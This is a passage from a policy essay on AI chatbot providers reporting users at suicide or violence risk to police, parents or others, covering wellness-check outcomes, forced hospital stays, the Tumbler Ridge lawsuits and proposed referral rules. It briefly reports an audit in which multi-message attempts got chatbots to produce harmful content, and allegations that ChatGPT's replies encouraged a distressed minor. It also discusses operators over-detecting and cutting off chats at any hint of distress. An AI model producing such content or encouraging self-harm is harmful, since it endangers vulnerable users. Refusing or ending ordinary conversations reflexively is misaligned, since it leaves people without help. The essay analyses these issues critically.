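Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024), a report by a crisis line run by trans people, calls for an end to all interventions without consent. It draws mainly on the accounts of people who sought help. Their experiences are a reason to make such interventions rarer, but a complete ban would leave some callers without rescue during a suicide attempt, as has already happened on crisis lines. Researchers who listened in on calls to an earlier American network in 2003 and 2004 heard 33 suicide attempts in progress. Counsellors sent emergency services in six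 cases. Eight callers changed their minds, but in ten cases the counsellors attempted no rescue. Drapeau writes that this led to the line's guidelines on imminent risk.

An AI company that refers Ana to the police is more like a worried relative who calls 988 than like a counsellor. In six months of 2021, when someone called about another person at imminent risk, counsellors sent help without that person's consent in 28% of cases and with it in 16%. The policy tells centres to try to reach the person directly in such cases. A company can do that more easily than a relative can, because Ana is already typing to its product.

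### When the police arrive

In January 2024, a Louisville yoga instructor named Kabira Yakini shut herself in her room and went on Facebook Live to vent. Her son had run away and she had been looking for work for a year. She said she wished she and her children could leave this earth painlessly, and someone called 911.

MindSite News' *Police Often Use Force on Black People* (2025) describes what followed. Yakini told the officers at her door that she was fine, that her sister was on the way and that she would go to hospital with her. An officer forced his way in and threw her to the ground, banging her head, and the officers took her to hospital against her will. By the next day she was out and speaking at a press conference. The officers had reason to take her words seriously, especially because she had mentioned her children. But they had a peaceful way to get her to a doctor, because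 her sister was coming.

Louisville has a programme that sends clinicians instead of police, but Yakini later learned that her case did not qualify because a third party had made the call. An AI company would also be a third party, so in a city with such a rule its referral would bring the police even if it had asked for a clinician.

MindSite News and journalism students at Northwestern University matched 911 calls about mental health with police use-of-force records in 16 American cities over about a decade. They found almost 5,000 incidents of non-fatal force, or 78 for every death. The total covers very different events, from gunshot wounds to handcuffing, because police departments define force differently. Their article gives no total number of calls, so it does not show how likely a visit is to end in force.

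Black people bear a disproportionate share of this harm. In Chicago, they make up 27% of residents but were the subject of two-thirds of the incidents. Most of the city's mental-health calls came from mainly Black neighbourhoods, which may explain much of the difference but would not make an unnecessary visit any safer for them. A detector with equal error rates across groups could still do more harm to Black users if its alerts led to police visits.

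Shootings are rarer and better documented. *Mental and behavioral health characteristics among individuals injuriously shot by police* (Ward, Fix and colleagues, 2025) reviewed public reports on 10,615 people whom American police shot and injured between 2015 and 2020. Of these, 2,454 (23%) showed signs of mental illness or substance use. Two-thirds of that group died, compared with 52% of the others. The encounter had started as a response to a suicidal or behavioural crisis for 563 of them (about 94 a year) and as a wellbeing check for 91 (about 15 a year). An earlier analysis, *National Burden of Injury and Deaths From Shootings by Police* (2024), found that shootings after wellbeing checks were among the most often fatal.

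According to Ward and colleagues, 81% of the people in these mental-health cases had threatened or used violence against others, and about half had a gun. Ten percent showed only signs of self-harm. A clinician or other non-police responder was present at 1% of the shootings, which could mean that clinicians prevent shootings or that cities seldom send clinicians. The racial pattern also differs from the one for non-fatal force. Black people were 15% of those shot in mental-health cases and 23% of those shot in other cases, though race was unknown for about a fifth of the people in the mental-health cases.

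More recent figures cover only deaths. Mapping Police Violence's *U.S. Police Violence in 2025* (2026) counts at least 1,314 people killed by American police that year. It identifies mental-health symptoms in 260 of them. In 231 of those cases, the police had come because someone asked for help.

Wellness checks probably end in death very rarely, since Meta alone makes thousands of referrals a year, though not all of them lead to a visit by American police. The United States has no standardised national data on police use of force, so nobody can calculate the risk accurately. AI companies that refer users could help by recording what happened after each visit. The 988 centres already have to confirm, at a minimum, that responders reached the person.

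Police visits can also get people into care. In *Role of the police in linking individuals experiencing mental health crises*, a Dutch study of 321 people, officers handled about half of the crises themselves, for example by calming the person or finding a relative to look after them. They contacted mental-health services in 27% of cases and took 14% of people to a crisis centre for evaluation. *A trans-disciplinary approach to assessing police responses to mental heath crisis* cites research suggesting that the police are a key route to care for about one in ten people who are not yet in contact with mental-health services. These studies make police visits easier to defend where officers have somewhere to take people and rarely use force, but neither shows that police visits work better than visits from a mobile crisis team.

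### Involuntary hospital stays

Doctors try to hospitalise the patients in most danger, so comparing those patients with the ones they release is a poor way to tell whether hospital helps. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) addresses this problem by using the fact that some doctors hospitalise far more readily than others.

Emanuel and colleagues studied Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone reports that a person is a danger to themselves or others because of mental illness, the police may bring that person to an emergency department. The next free doctor usually does the evaluation and can order a stay of up to five days. Within a shift, which doctor a patient sees is therefore close to random. They found that patients of stricter and more lenient doctors had similar observed characteristics.

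The sample covered 16,630 first evaluations of working-age adults between June 2014 and the end of 2023. Doctors hospitalised 78% of the patients. A doctor near the lenient end of the range hospitalised 64%, and one near the strict end hospitalised 93%.

As a simplified example of the method, suppose that a strict doctor hospitalises 90% of patients and a lenient one 65%, and that the death rate is 0.25 percentage points higher among the strict doctor's patients. The two groups differ only in the extra 25% whom the strict doctor hospitalised, so those patients must account for the whole difference. Dividing 0.25 by 25% gives an average increase of one percentage point in their risk of death.

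Among patients whom some doctors would hospitalise and others would release, the study found that hospitalisation raised the share who died by suicide or overdose within three months from 1.1% to 2.1%. It also raised the share charged with a violent crime from 3.3% to 5.9%.

The result applies to these "judgment call" patients, who made up about 43% of the sample. It doesn't cover people so clearly in danger that every doctor would hospitalise them, and a hospital stay may well save many of those people. Released patients usually got a referral to voluntary outpatient care, so the result doesn't compare hospital with doing nothing. The county also hospitalises an unusually high share of the people it evaluates, so a borderline patient elsewhere may be more ill and benefit more from a hospital stay. The measure of death includes accidental overdoses.

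Emanuel and colleagues looked for reasons hospital might do harm. Among patients with employment records, earnings fell by $1,128, or about 19%, in the following quarter. Homeless shelter use rose among patients who had not recently used one. The hospital stays did not lead to more outpatient treatment afterwards. A person who loses a job or home during a crisis may leave hospital with more reason for despair than when she arrived, although the study is not proof that this caused the deaths.

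None of these patients came in because of an AI alert. Almost half were reported by family and friends, who had usually seen or heard something alarming in person. Alerts like Ana's, or those that led to involuntary examinations of pupils in Florida, would probably bring in many people whose danger is less clear. The Pittsburgh result suggests that if doctors hospitalised the borderline cases, some would be worse off than if nobody had been told.

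### People who keep suicidal thoughts to themselves

People who fear the police or a hospital can avoid both by saying nothing. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults, cited by Drapeau, 41% worried that contacting 988 would bring law enforcement, and 40% worried that it would lead to a forced hospital stay. 988 sends someone far less often than these fears imply.

*It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent cited fear of practical consequences, above all involuntary hospitalisation, which some expected even for mild thoughts. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were reduced or controlled. The sample is small and includes only people who concealed their thoughts, so it can't show how common concealment is.

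McGillivray and colleagues surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had recently had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental-health professional. Of those who answered the question, 39% had never told the professional about the thoughts. The most common reason was concern that the professional would not keep them confidential. Young people who trusted the professional more were more likely to disclose their suicidal thoughts.

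Fear of consequences only partly explains why people don't tell clinicians about suicidal thoughts. In *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians*, Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues (2025) questioned 6,770 adults in 12 countries who had ever had such thoughts. The share who had hidden them from a clinician ranged from 7% in Taiwan to 48% in the United States, and the most common reasons were what the researchers classed as "negative internal experiences". NEJM Journal Watch summarises interviews with 26 people who attempted suicide within 60 days of denying suicidal thoughts at a clinic visit. Some had feared an overreaction, but others had no such thoughts to report at the visit because the thoughts started later, under the influence of alcohol or drugs.

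People can also reveal only part of the truth. One patient in *I just held it to myself*, a study of suicidal thoughts during pregnancy and after birth, told her therapist that she had such thoughts but not that she was about to act on them. If chatbot users did the same, a detector would still find many people with suicidal thoughts but would miss the details that show who is in immediate danger.

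Uncertainty about what will be reported makes the fear worse. A student quoted in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* held back from her university counsellor because she was studying in another state and did not know its reporting laws. Clinicians interviewed for *They’ll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation* address this uncertainty by explaining early on that suicidal thoughts alone do not mean going to hospital. An assistant's provider could likewise tell users exactly what leads to a notification or a referral, though this would reassure Ana only if the real threshold were high.

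### Do chatbot users hold back?

People may be more open with software than with other people. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them in a phone interview less than 24 hours later. Suicidal thoughts come and go, so some of those denials may have been true.

Miers and Yeh argue that conversations with chatbots are more candid because providers generally don't contact the police. They don't measure this effect, and providers have since become more willing to tell others. *What If AI Chatbots Are Saving Lives* (Omary and Huddleston, May 2026) cites a study of more than 1,000 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, in which 30 said without being asked that it had saved them from suicide. Such reports are a reason to worry about driving people away, but they don't show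 what would have happened without the chatbot, or whether alerts would have kept those users from confiding in it.

No one has measured how alerts affect what people tell chatbots. Studies of therapy clients suggest that people will probably be somewhat less candid, but they are a poor guide to how much less. Chatbot users have more ways than therapy clients to get help without being identified, such as opening another app, using a false name or asking about "a friend". On the other hand, many users may never read the policy or hear of an arrest.

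Meta's alerts to parents began in only four countries, so researchers could study how the alerts affect teenagers by comparing countries with and without them, until they are available worldwide. Researchers could measure how often supervised teenagers mentioned self-harm to Meta AI before and after the launch, and compare the change with that in countries where alerts had not started. They would also need anonymous surveys, since a fall in such messages could mean that teenagers felt better, hid more of their thoughts or moved to another chatbot.

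### People reached because someone else was told

Some people will not ask for help, no matter how safe it is. Speaking of Suicide's *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (2025) is an essay by someone who, at 25, wrote a suicide note telling worried parents not to blame themselves: "I kept this to myself on purpose." The parents never had reason to read the note. In the Australian survey, 80 people who had recently seen a professional had told nobody about their suicidal thoughts.

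When other people do know that someone is at risk, they sometimes get help to a person who would not have called. In the same six months of 2021, American crisis centres recorded 4,649 calls from third parties about a person at imminent risk. Madi, the pupil in Missouri, got help in a similar way after a software alert, and a ban on telling third parties would have prevented that help.

To weigh these people against those who would stop confiding, let *h* be the average good that a chatbot's own response does for a suicidal user, and *g* the extra good of telling someone else. Suppose a share *d* of suicidal users stop confiding because of the alerts, and the system detects a share *s* of those who continue. For suicidal users as a group, the alerts do more good than harm when:

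(1 − *d*)*sg* > *dh*

If the system detects 80% of cases and one user in ten stops confiding in the chatbot, telling someone else has to add at least 14% to the good that the chat already does to make up for the loss. If half stop, it has to add at least 125%. The detection rate and the shares of users who stop are invented, and the formula leaves out everyone flagged by mistake. It also assumes that people who stop confiding in the chatbot get no help elsewhere, although some might call a friend.

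The answer depends heavily on the response to the alert. If someone has already begun an attempt, an ambulance may save her life while a message on a screen may do almost nothing, so *g* is very large compared with *h*. For someone in Ana's position, repeated calls from a sister could add a good deal, and Ana has less reason to go silent if she chose her sister as the contact. A police visit that ends in a borderline hospital stay could make *g* negative, and then the alert would do harm even if nobody stopped confiding.

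## How do these exceptions grow?

Whether an alert does more good than harm depends on what triggers it and who receives it, and an operator can change both after people have signed up. OpenAI's alerts to parents began with signs of acute distress. In July 2026, the company extended them to cases where it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). It is also working on notifying parents when it pauses a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence. Most parents would probably want to know, but the alerts, which began as help for teenagers in distress, now also cover misconduct.

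Function creep is the spread of a system or its data to purposes beyond the one that justified it. Bert-Jaap Koops, a Dutch legal scholar, asked in *The Concept of Function Creep* (2021) why people call some expansions creep and others innovation. He defined function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in what a data-processing system properly does. The system must start doing a different kind of thing, not just more of the same, and the change must happen without the debate it deserves. By this definition, openly extending a detector after a public debate isn't function creep, though it may be a mistake.

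A care-based exception can grow when a company acts on weaker evidence, looks for new dangers, draws on more data or reuses the data for something else. It can also grow when a legislature turns a permission into a duty.

### Lower thresholds after Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to report her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report her. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

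On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed two members of her family at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five children and a member of staff before killing herself. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

The people suing OpenAI allege that in June 2025 the software flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that a safety team recommended telling the police, and that company leaders overruled the team, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI denies that the executive they blame took part in the decision.

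O'Leary wrote her letter on 26 February, two days after Canadian ministers questioned OpenAI. She explained that the company had made its referral criteria "more flexible" to allow for users who do not state a target, means and timing. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June.

She dated the change to "several months" earlier, which suggests that OpenAI had already relaxed the criteria when the shooting happened. The company did not answer when reporters asked exactly when it made the change, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. If the change came first, it did not lead OpenAI to report the June account before the killings.

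Users could hardly have noticed the change in how much evidence a reviewer needed before calling a risk imminent. According to Gizmodo, a reviewer in 2025 could report someone who posed an imminent threat to others. By April 2026, OpenAI's published standard was an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", which if anything sounds stricter. The change fits the "imperceptibly" in Koops's definition, at least until the letter, but it fits "transformative" less well because the purpose was still to prevent violence.

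The looser criteria have not led to mass reporting. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or just over two a day. Meta made about 52 a day in 2025 over posts that suggested a risk of suicide. If ChatGPT still had about 800 million weekly users, OpenAI referred roughly one in four million. But as Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, OpenAI gave no baseline, so readers cannot tell how many referrals the new criteria added.

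### The lawsuits over a duty to warn

Families and victims filed seven suits in April 2026. That month, Sam Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police, and David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Thirty more plaintiffs sued in September. The provincial government and the school district also sued, bringing the total to 41 suits by November.

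The plaintiffs want a court to extend the *Tarasoff* duty from therapists to OpenAI. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that ChatGPT played a therapist's role for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, that neither it nor Altman had a duty to warn, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

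A year earlier, Altman had argued for the privacy of such conversations by comparing them to talks with doctors and lawyers. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since a legislature could protect the conversations without making companies liable for them. But Diamantis predicted that companies would choose whichever comparison suited them, and OpenAI has compared ChatGPT to a doctor when asking for privacy and to a book when resisting liability. If OpenAI wins, it will still be allowed to report users but won't be required to.

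On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, apart from narrow redactions and the exchanges about weapons. She found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She was deciding only whether to keep documents sealed, so her finding does not settle the question for other cases. Still, a user like Ana now has less reason to assume that the Act limits what OpenAI may disclose.

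Corley also wrote that a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to a person who identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health. If the replies encouraged her, as the plaintiffs allege, a lower threshold for calling the police addresses only part of the problem. OpenAI could have prevented the rest by building a product that answered her differently, without reporting anything to anyone.

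### New targets for a crisis service

ThroughLine, a small New Zealand company, keeps a list of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired it to direct users to a suitable service when their software detects signs of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder. In April 2026, its founder, Elliot Taylor, said the company was exploring ways to cover violent extremism too, according to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026). ThroughLine was in talks with the Christchurch Call, a group formed to fight online hate after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand. A tool for this would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to mental-health services.

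This can be defended as a form of care. Taylor says the struggles people disclose to chatbots now include flirtations with extremism. Someone moving towards violence may also be lonely and frightened. Offering a helpline is a mild response, since the user can ignore it. Henry Fraser, an AI researcher at Queensland University of Technology, called the tool "a good and necessary idea", although he thought its success could depend on the follow-up and the services behind it.

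Still, the extremism tool would differ in kind from ThroughLine's existing categories, which mostly concern people who may need protection or treatment. It would also protect other people from the user, and its detector would have to judge political and religious views, most of which are lawful even when they are ugly. It could also have a wider audience, since an adviser to the Christchurch Call hoped to offer it to moderators of gaming forums and to parents and caregivers who want to "weed out extremism". ThroughLine had not decided whether to include alerts to the authorities. If it did, software first used to find Ana a crisis line could also report someone else for his opinions.

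Nobody has taken that step, and Taylor himself warned that governments could make matters worse by pressing platforms to cut off users who raise sensitive subjects, because a person who discloses a crisis and is then cut off may be left without support, and no one will know. Six months later, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when someone seemed fixated on violence. Ending a chat may stop the assistant from helping with a violent plan, which is a good reason to do it, but it also removes the chance to calm the person down.

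### Wider data about each user

A detector can also grow by covering more of what a person has written. OpenAI argued in April 2026 that a message may seem harmless by itself while a pattern across conversations suggests something more worrying. In May it described safety summaries that can carry such signs from one chat to another, so the system could assess Ana's sleeplessness and her later remark together.

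Bayes' rule shows how much this could help. Suppose that 0.15% of users are planning suicide, and that they are ten times as likely as other users to write a sentence like Ana's. The sentence raises the probability from 0.15% to about 1.5%. If they are also three times as likely to have mentioned sleeping badly, the earlier chat raises it to about 4.3%. These ratios are invented, and multiplying them is valid only if the two signs are independent both among people who are planning suicide and among people who aren't. Ana's may not be, because a damp flat could both keep her awake and make her want to leave. In that case, the older message adds little, and the system will overestimate her risk by counting the effects of the flat twice.

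Context can also show that someone meant no harm. If Ana had complained about her landlord all month, a system with a record of those complaints would have good reason to treat her sentence as innocent. But to have that context, the system must keep a record of her landlord, her sleep and whatever else may turn out to matter. No fact about a person is obviously irrelevant to her state of mind, so the argument for context sets no natural limit on what to keep or for how long.

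California legislators have considered the opposite approach for children. SB 1119, a bill on companion chatbots, would make an "ephemeral mode" the default, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The operator would have to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to longer storage. The bill would also require operators to notify parents of serious risks. The default setting would give a child more privacy, but it would leave the operator with less information for detecting those risks, since a remark about sleep from three weeks ago would already be deleted.

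### Secondary use of crisis conversations

Crisis Text Line, an American charity, answers people in distress by text message. In 2018, it set up Loris, a for-profit company that sold software to help customer-service staff handle difficult conversations. The charity gave Loris anonymised data from people who had texted for help. Politico reported this in January 2022, and the charity ended the arrangement within days.

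Defenders of the arrangement pointed out that the data carried no names, that the terms of service disclosed the sharing, and that a successful company could have helped to pay for a free crisis service. But someone who is thinking of suicide is unlikely to study terms of service, and even with her name removed, the conversation is still about her death, not customer service. danah boyd, a technology researcher on the charity's board who had supported the arrangement, later wrote that it had been wrong to share the data.

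This is a much clearer case of function creep than OpenAI's new criteria. The purpose changed from care to commerce, and most of the people concerned learned of it from the press, if at all. Public criticism quickly reversed the change.

An AI company could face the same temptation for better reasons. Hanson explains that developers need large amounts of real clinical data to train accurate suicide detectors. Removing identifying details often removes context the model needs to learn from, but keeping more of that context raises the risk that someone could identify the person. A company that wants to reduce false alerts can therefore have a reason to keep and reuse the most private conversations it holds. Ana might accept this more readily than the use of her conversations for a sales tool, but the company would still be using them for something other than answering her.

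### From permission to duty

The companies chose to do everything described so far. Several American states now require at least some detection. This is harder to call creep in Koops's sense, because elected legislators debated the laws in public. But the laws also make monitoring harder to reverse, because a company cannot legally switch off required detection even if it does not work.

California's SB 243, passed in 2025, bars an operator from offering a companion chatbot unless it has a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicidal content and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Operators must publish details of the protocol and, from July 2027, send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that contains no personal information about users. A person injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever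 is greater.

This duty is modest because it applies when someone expresses suicidal thoughts, and the required response stays within the chat. Other laws require more. Oregon's SB 1546 extends detection to self-harm "intent", which, according to Hanson, requires an operator to analyse inferred signals. This shifts the task from recognising a statement towards working out what someone means to do, which is much harder.

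Several of the laws require "evidence-based methods" without defining them. Connecticut's SB 5 instead calls for operators to respond using "clinical best practices and expertise", which may be just as unclear. None of these laws sets a threshold for ending a conversation. A cautious operator facing an undefined standard will probably detect too much rather than too little, because sending a needless crisis message is easier to defend than failing to send a necessary one.

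The duty to detect also conflicts with the Washington and Connecticut laws that protect inferred health data, and Vermont's H 814 would add the right to withdraw consent. The conflict is smaller than it looks for the mildest duties, because an operator could show Ana a crisis line number, add one to an anonymous total and delete the inference. The conflict becomes much harder to avoid once the operator must remember Ana's earlier warnings or tell someone about them.

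California's newer bills move in that direction. As amended in June 2026, SB 1119 would require an operator to notify a parent within 12 hours, by default, if a linked child's account shows a substantial risk of "covered harm". A parallel bill allowed 24 hours in its April version, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026). Both bills define covered harm as harm caused by using the chatbot, including foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe emotional harm, discrimination and highly offensive intrusions on privacy. Parents could therefore receive alerts about financial harm as well as suicide. The bills would also require operators to warn children that a parent may hear of such risks, a step missing from OpenAI's and Meta's descriptions of their own alerts.

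In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed a broader duty in a draft for public comment. Providers of human-like AI services would have to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The draft put nearly every power that OpenAI keeps separate into one rule, and it covered dependence as well as danger to life.

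A legislature can also demand safety without demanding more monitoring of users. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested four companies' chatbots against six of the seven kinds of harmful content in Canada's Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act. Of 420 attempts to elicit such content, each over several messages, 35% fully succeeded. The rate was 2% for Anthropic's model and 62% for Google's, which suggests that the worst performers could do far better, and the paper argues for minimum standards on this basis. A standard for what chatbots may produce would require companies to check requests and answers, but not to decide whether Ana is suicidal or to tell her sister.

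After reading OpenAI's letter, Eby called for a national threshold above which every company must report, because firms "cannot be trusted to set their own". A common threshold would at least be public, but it would also remove companies' discretion not to report, as the Tennessee law on school threats did for the staff who reported a 13-year-old's joke.

### Who gets the blame

Much of this growth happens because companies are blamed more for missing a threat than for raising a false alarm. If a company misses someone who goes on to kill, journalists find the account, ministers summon executives and families sue. Eby publicly called OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation inexcusable and disgraceful, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). A harmless person who is visited by the police because of a company's report is usually embarrassed, has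 little to sue for and would rather nobody knew. There is also no record of the people who stop confiding in a chatbot.

In the earlier break-even example, alerts were worthwhile when more than about 5% were correct. Suppose the company takes the full blame for each missed case but bears only a tenth of the harm from each false alert. For the company, alerts then become worthwhile when about 0.5% are correct. It would accept up to 200 false alerts for every correct one, although users as a whole would be better off if it stopped at 20.

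The imbalance has limits. Reviewers cost money, and the Pulitzer Center describes OpenAI's as a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it must read. Users may leave a company they think informs on them, and the arrest of a Florida woman who used Claude as a diary drew a lot of attention. Many missed cases also stay hidden, because nobody may ever connect a suicide with a chat.

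The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of the opposite bias, alleging that it kept quiet in June 2025 to protect its brand. If they are right, OpenAI had an incentive to make too few reports when staying quiet had few consequences, and may have an incentive to make too many now that its silence has led to 41 lawsuits. Neither incentive depends much on how dangerous a particular user is.

### Learning from failure

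Defenders of wider criteria can argue that this is how organisations improve. OpenAI consulted mental-health, behavioural and law-enforcement experts when it relaxed its criteria. If its reviewers wanted to call the police before anyone had died, as the plaintiffs allege, then people who had read the conversations already found the old rule too strict. On the known facts, this change is better described as learning than as function creep.

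It is weaker as evidence that the new criteria are right, because a company can always write a rule that would have caught a case it already knows about. Whether the criteria are right depends on how many other people they would have caught, and on what the police could have done about the real attacker eight months before the attack. Eby believes the attack could have been prevented. Officers might have found a reason to act, or they might have met a teenager who denied everything.

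The best test of a change in criteria would be how many of the referrals it adds concern a real danger. Suppose the old criteria produced 100 referrals in a quarter, of which 30 concerned a real danger, and the new ones produce 200. If 55 of the 200 concern a real danger, the company has identified 25 more dangerous people with the extra 100 referrals and has probably learned something. If only 32 do, it has identified two more and sent the police to 98 people who did not need them. The total is 200 in both cases, so publishing only that figure would not show which had happened.

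To fill in those numbers, researchers would need the date and wording of each change, the number of accounts flagged and reviewed, and what the police found. They would also need to follow up some users whom reviewers decided not to report. The history of the criteria would be informative too. An organisation that learns from its errors should sometimes narrow its criteria after false alarms, as the Lawrence school district did when it adjusted its software, while one that only widens them is responding to blame.

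OpenAI already publishes some counts of this kind. In the second half of 2025, it received 10 emergency requests for user data from governments and disclosed data in response to one. In the first half of 2026, it received 28 and made more than 126,000 reports of child sexual exploitation, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will include data on how it handles threats of violence. But the report will cover only the second half of 2026, and OpenAI had loosened its criteria by February. Unless the company also publishes figures from before the change, outsiders won't be able to tell what the change achieved.

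## Which limits would hold such exceptions to their purpose?

Better figures from OpenAI would show how it uses its discretion, but someone still has to decide how much discretion a provider should have. Two recent proposals address that question for threats to other people, and much of what they require would also protect a user like Ana.

### Rules for reporting threats

New York University's Center on Tech Policy wants to separate what a provider handles itself from what it reports to the government. Under its framework, summarised in the Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911*, providers would report credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence to the government after a person had reviewed them. Providers could choose their own response to content that was worrying but not clearly illegal. If the case was linked to a personal crisis, they might direct the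 user to the 988 line.

The framework would require providers to adopt, publish and follow a policy for escalating violent content. Unlike the state laws that require suicide detection, it would impose no general duty to monitor. But it would not stop a company from choosing to scan everyone.

The framework holds a provider accountable for carrying out its policy in good faith. A provider could follow a vague policy in good faith, so the policy needs enough detail for an outsider to tell when the provider has broken it. The threshold could also be too high if "specific" means that the user has to name a victim, because someone who has bought a weapon and writes about killing strangers might not meet it.

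Others would make reporting compulsory. The New York Times' *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) describes a proposal from Marple, who runs the AI-risk nonprofit Maiden Labs. Chatbot companies would file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do for transactions that may be linked to crime. Zadig, Yahoo's security chief, objects that this might turn companies into agents of the government. Their investigations could then count as unreasonable searches under the Constitution, which might make it harder to convict the dangerous people they found. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warns that more reports might overwhelm the police, who can do little with any that are not "timely, relevant and actionable".

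In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, the Canadian law professor Robert Diab opposes imposing duties on companies without the guidance they need to carry them out. He would rather bring more police and mental-health expertise into the design of detection protocols. His argument is persuasive against a duty to report that comes without guidance, but weaker against a duty with a clear threshold, because the threshold would itself be guidance.

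*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more detailed test, using Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. It compares AI conversations with counselling, online posts and private messages, and derives conditions for a police referral. A company must meet a "presumptive" condition unless it has published a narrow exception in advance.

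| Condition for a police referral | Strength |
|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required |
| Imminent harm | Presumptive |
| Identifiable target | Presumptive |
| A judgement based on facts in the conversation, reviewed by a person, with the deciding factors published | Required |
| A recipient suited to the risk, so that self-harm does not go to the police | Recommended |
| Only the necessary information, of kinds the company has disclosed | Required |
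| Separate control over using the conversation to punish the user | Recommended, for the state |
| Advance notice of criteria and procedures | Required |
| Telling the user once the risk has passed | Recommended |

The exception for unclear timing or targets applies only if the conversation shows concrete means and preparations, and a person confirms that the user intends to attack and could realistically do so. This would cover the man with a weapon and no named victim, but not someone who only writes that he hates his colleagues. The rule is better than requiring a date and a target in every case, and more predictable than OpenAI's "flexible" criteria.

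### What companies' policies leave out

Cheon and colleagues then compared their conditions with 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. No company disclosed which facts it uses to decide on a referral or whether it tells the user afterwards. None required an identifiable target. OpenAI was the only company to limit referrals to imminent risks to life or physical safety, and the only one to state that people decide whether to refer.

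Even OpenAI's result depends on which document a reader relies on. Its safety notice describes planned violence, but its later privacy policy also allows it to share data with governments to protect rights and property. None of the six companies explains which of its documents takes precedence. One sentence saying that the narrower document does would fix this, and would change very little for a company that already follows it.

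The three evaluators, all authors of the paper, agreed on 41 of 48 judgements. They assessed what companies disclose, so a company with a poor result may still have strict internal rules. But users cannot rely on rules they cannot read, and a court cannot easily hold the company to them.

It can also be unclear who answers for a decision. Aaronson and Moreno (2026), in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, observe that accountability in AI companies is spread among executives and system designers. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the plaintiffs and OpenAI still disagree about who made the decision in June 2025. A published policy should therefore name the position responsible for approving each kind of referral and any change to the criteria.

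### Trying the gentler response first

The mildest limit is to require help in the chat before any disclosure. According to Partnership on AI, most prominent AI companies already offer such help, from crisis line numbers to "grounding", which directs a distressed person's attention to their immediate surroundings. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* cites a study of people aged 12 to 21 in which 13% had used chatbots for mental-health advice, and more than 92% of those users found it helpful. People can find bad advice helpful, but a rule that drove them away from chatbots would deprive many of them of something they value.

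Keeping help in the chat prevents a false alarm from reaching anyone else, but it may not protect someone who ignores the help or has already begun a suicide attempt. The help can also become automatic. Techdirt predicts that California's law will lead chatbots to show the 988 crisis line number at any hint of distress or to end the conversation. A requirement to help should therefore have the chatbot ask what the person means and stay in the conversation, as well as give the number.

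A more forceful response should need better evidence. The earlier break-even calculation compared a response with doing nothing, but a company that can answer Ana has a better alternative than silence. Let *B*₁ be the good that help in the chat does when an alert is correct, and *C*₁ the harm it does when the alert is false. Let *B*₂ and *C*₂ be the totals if the company also notifies her sister. If *p* is the share of alerts that are correct, the notice is worth adding when:

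*p*(*B*₂ − *B*₁) > (1 − *p*)(*C*₂ − *C*₁)

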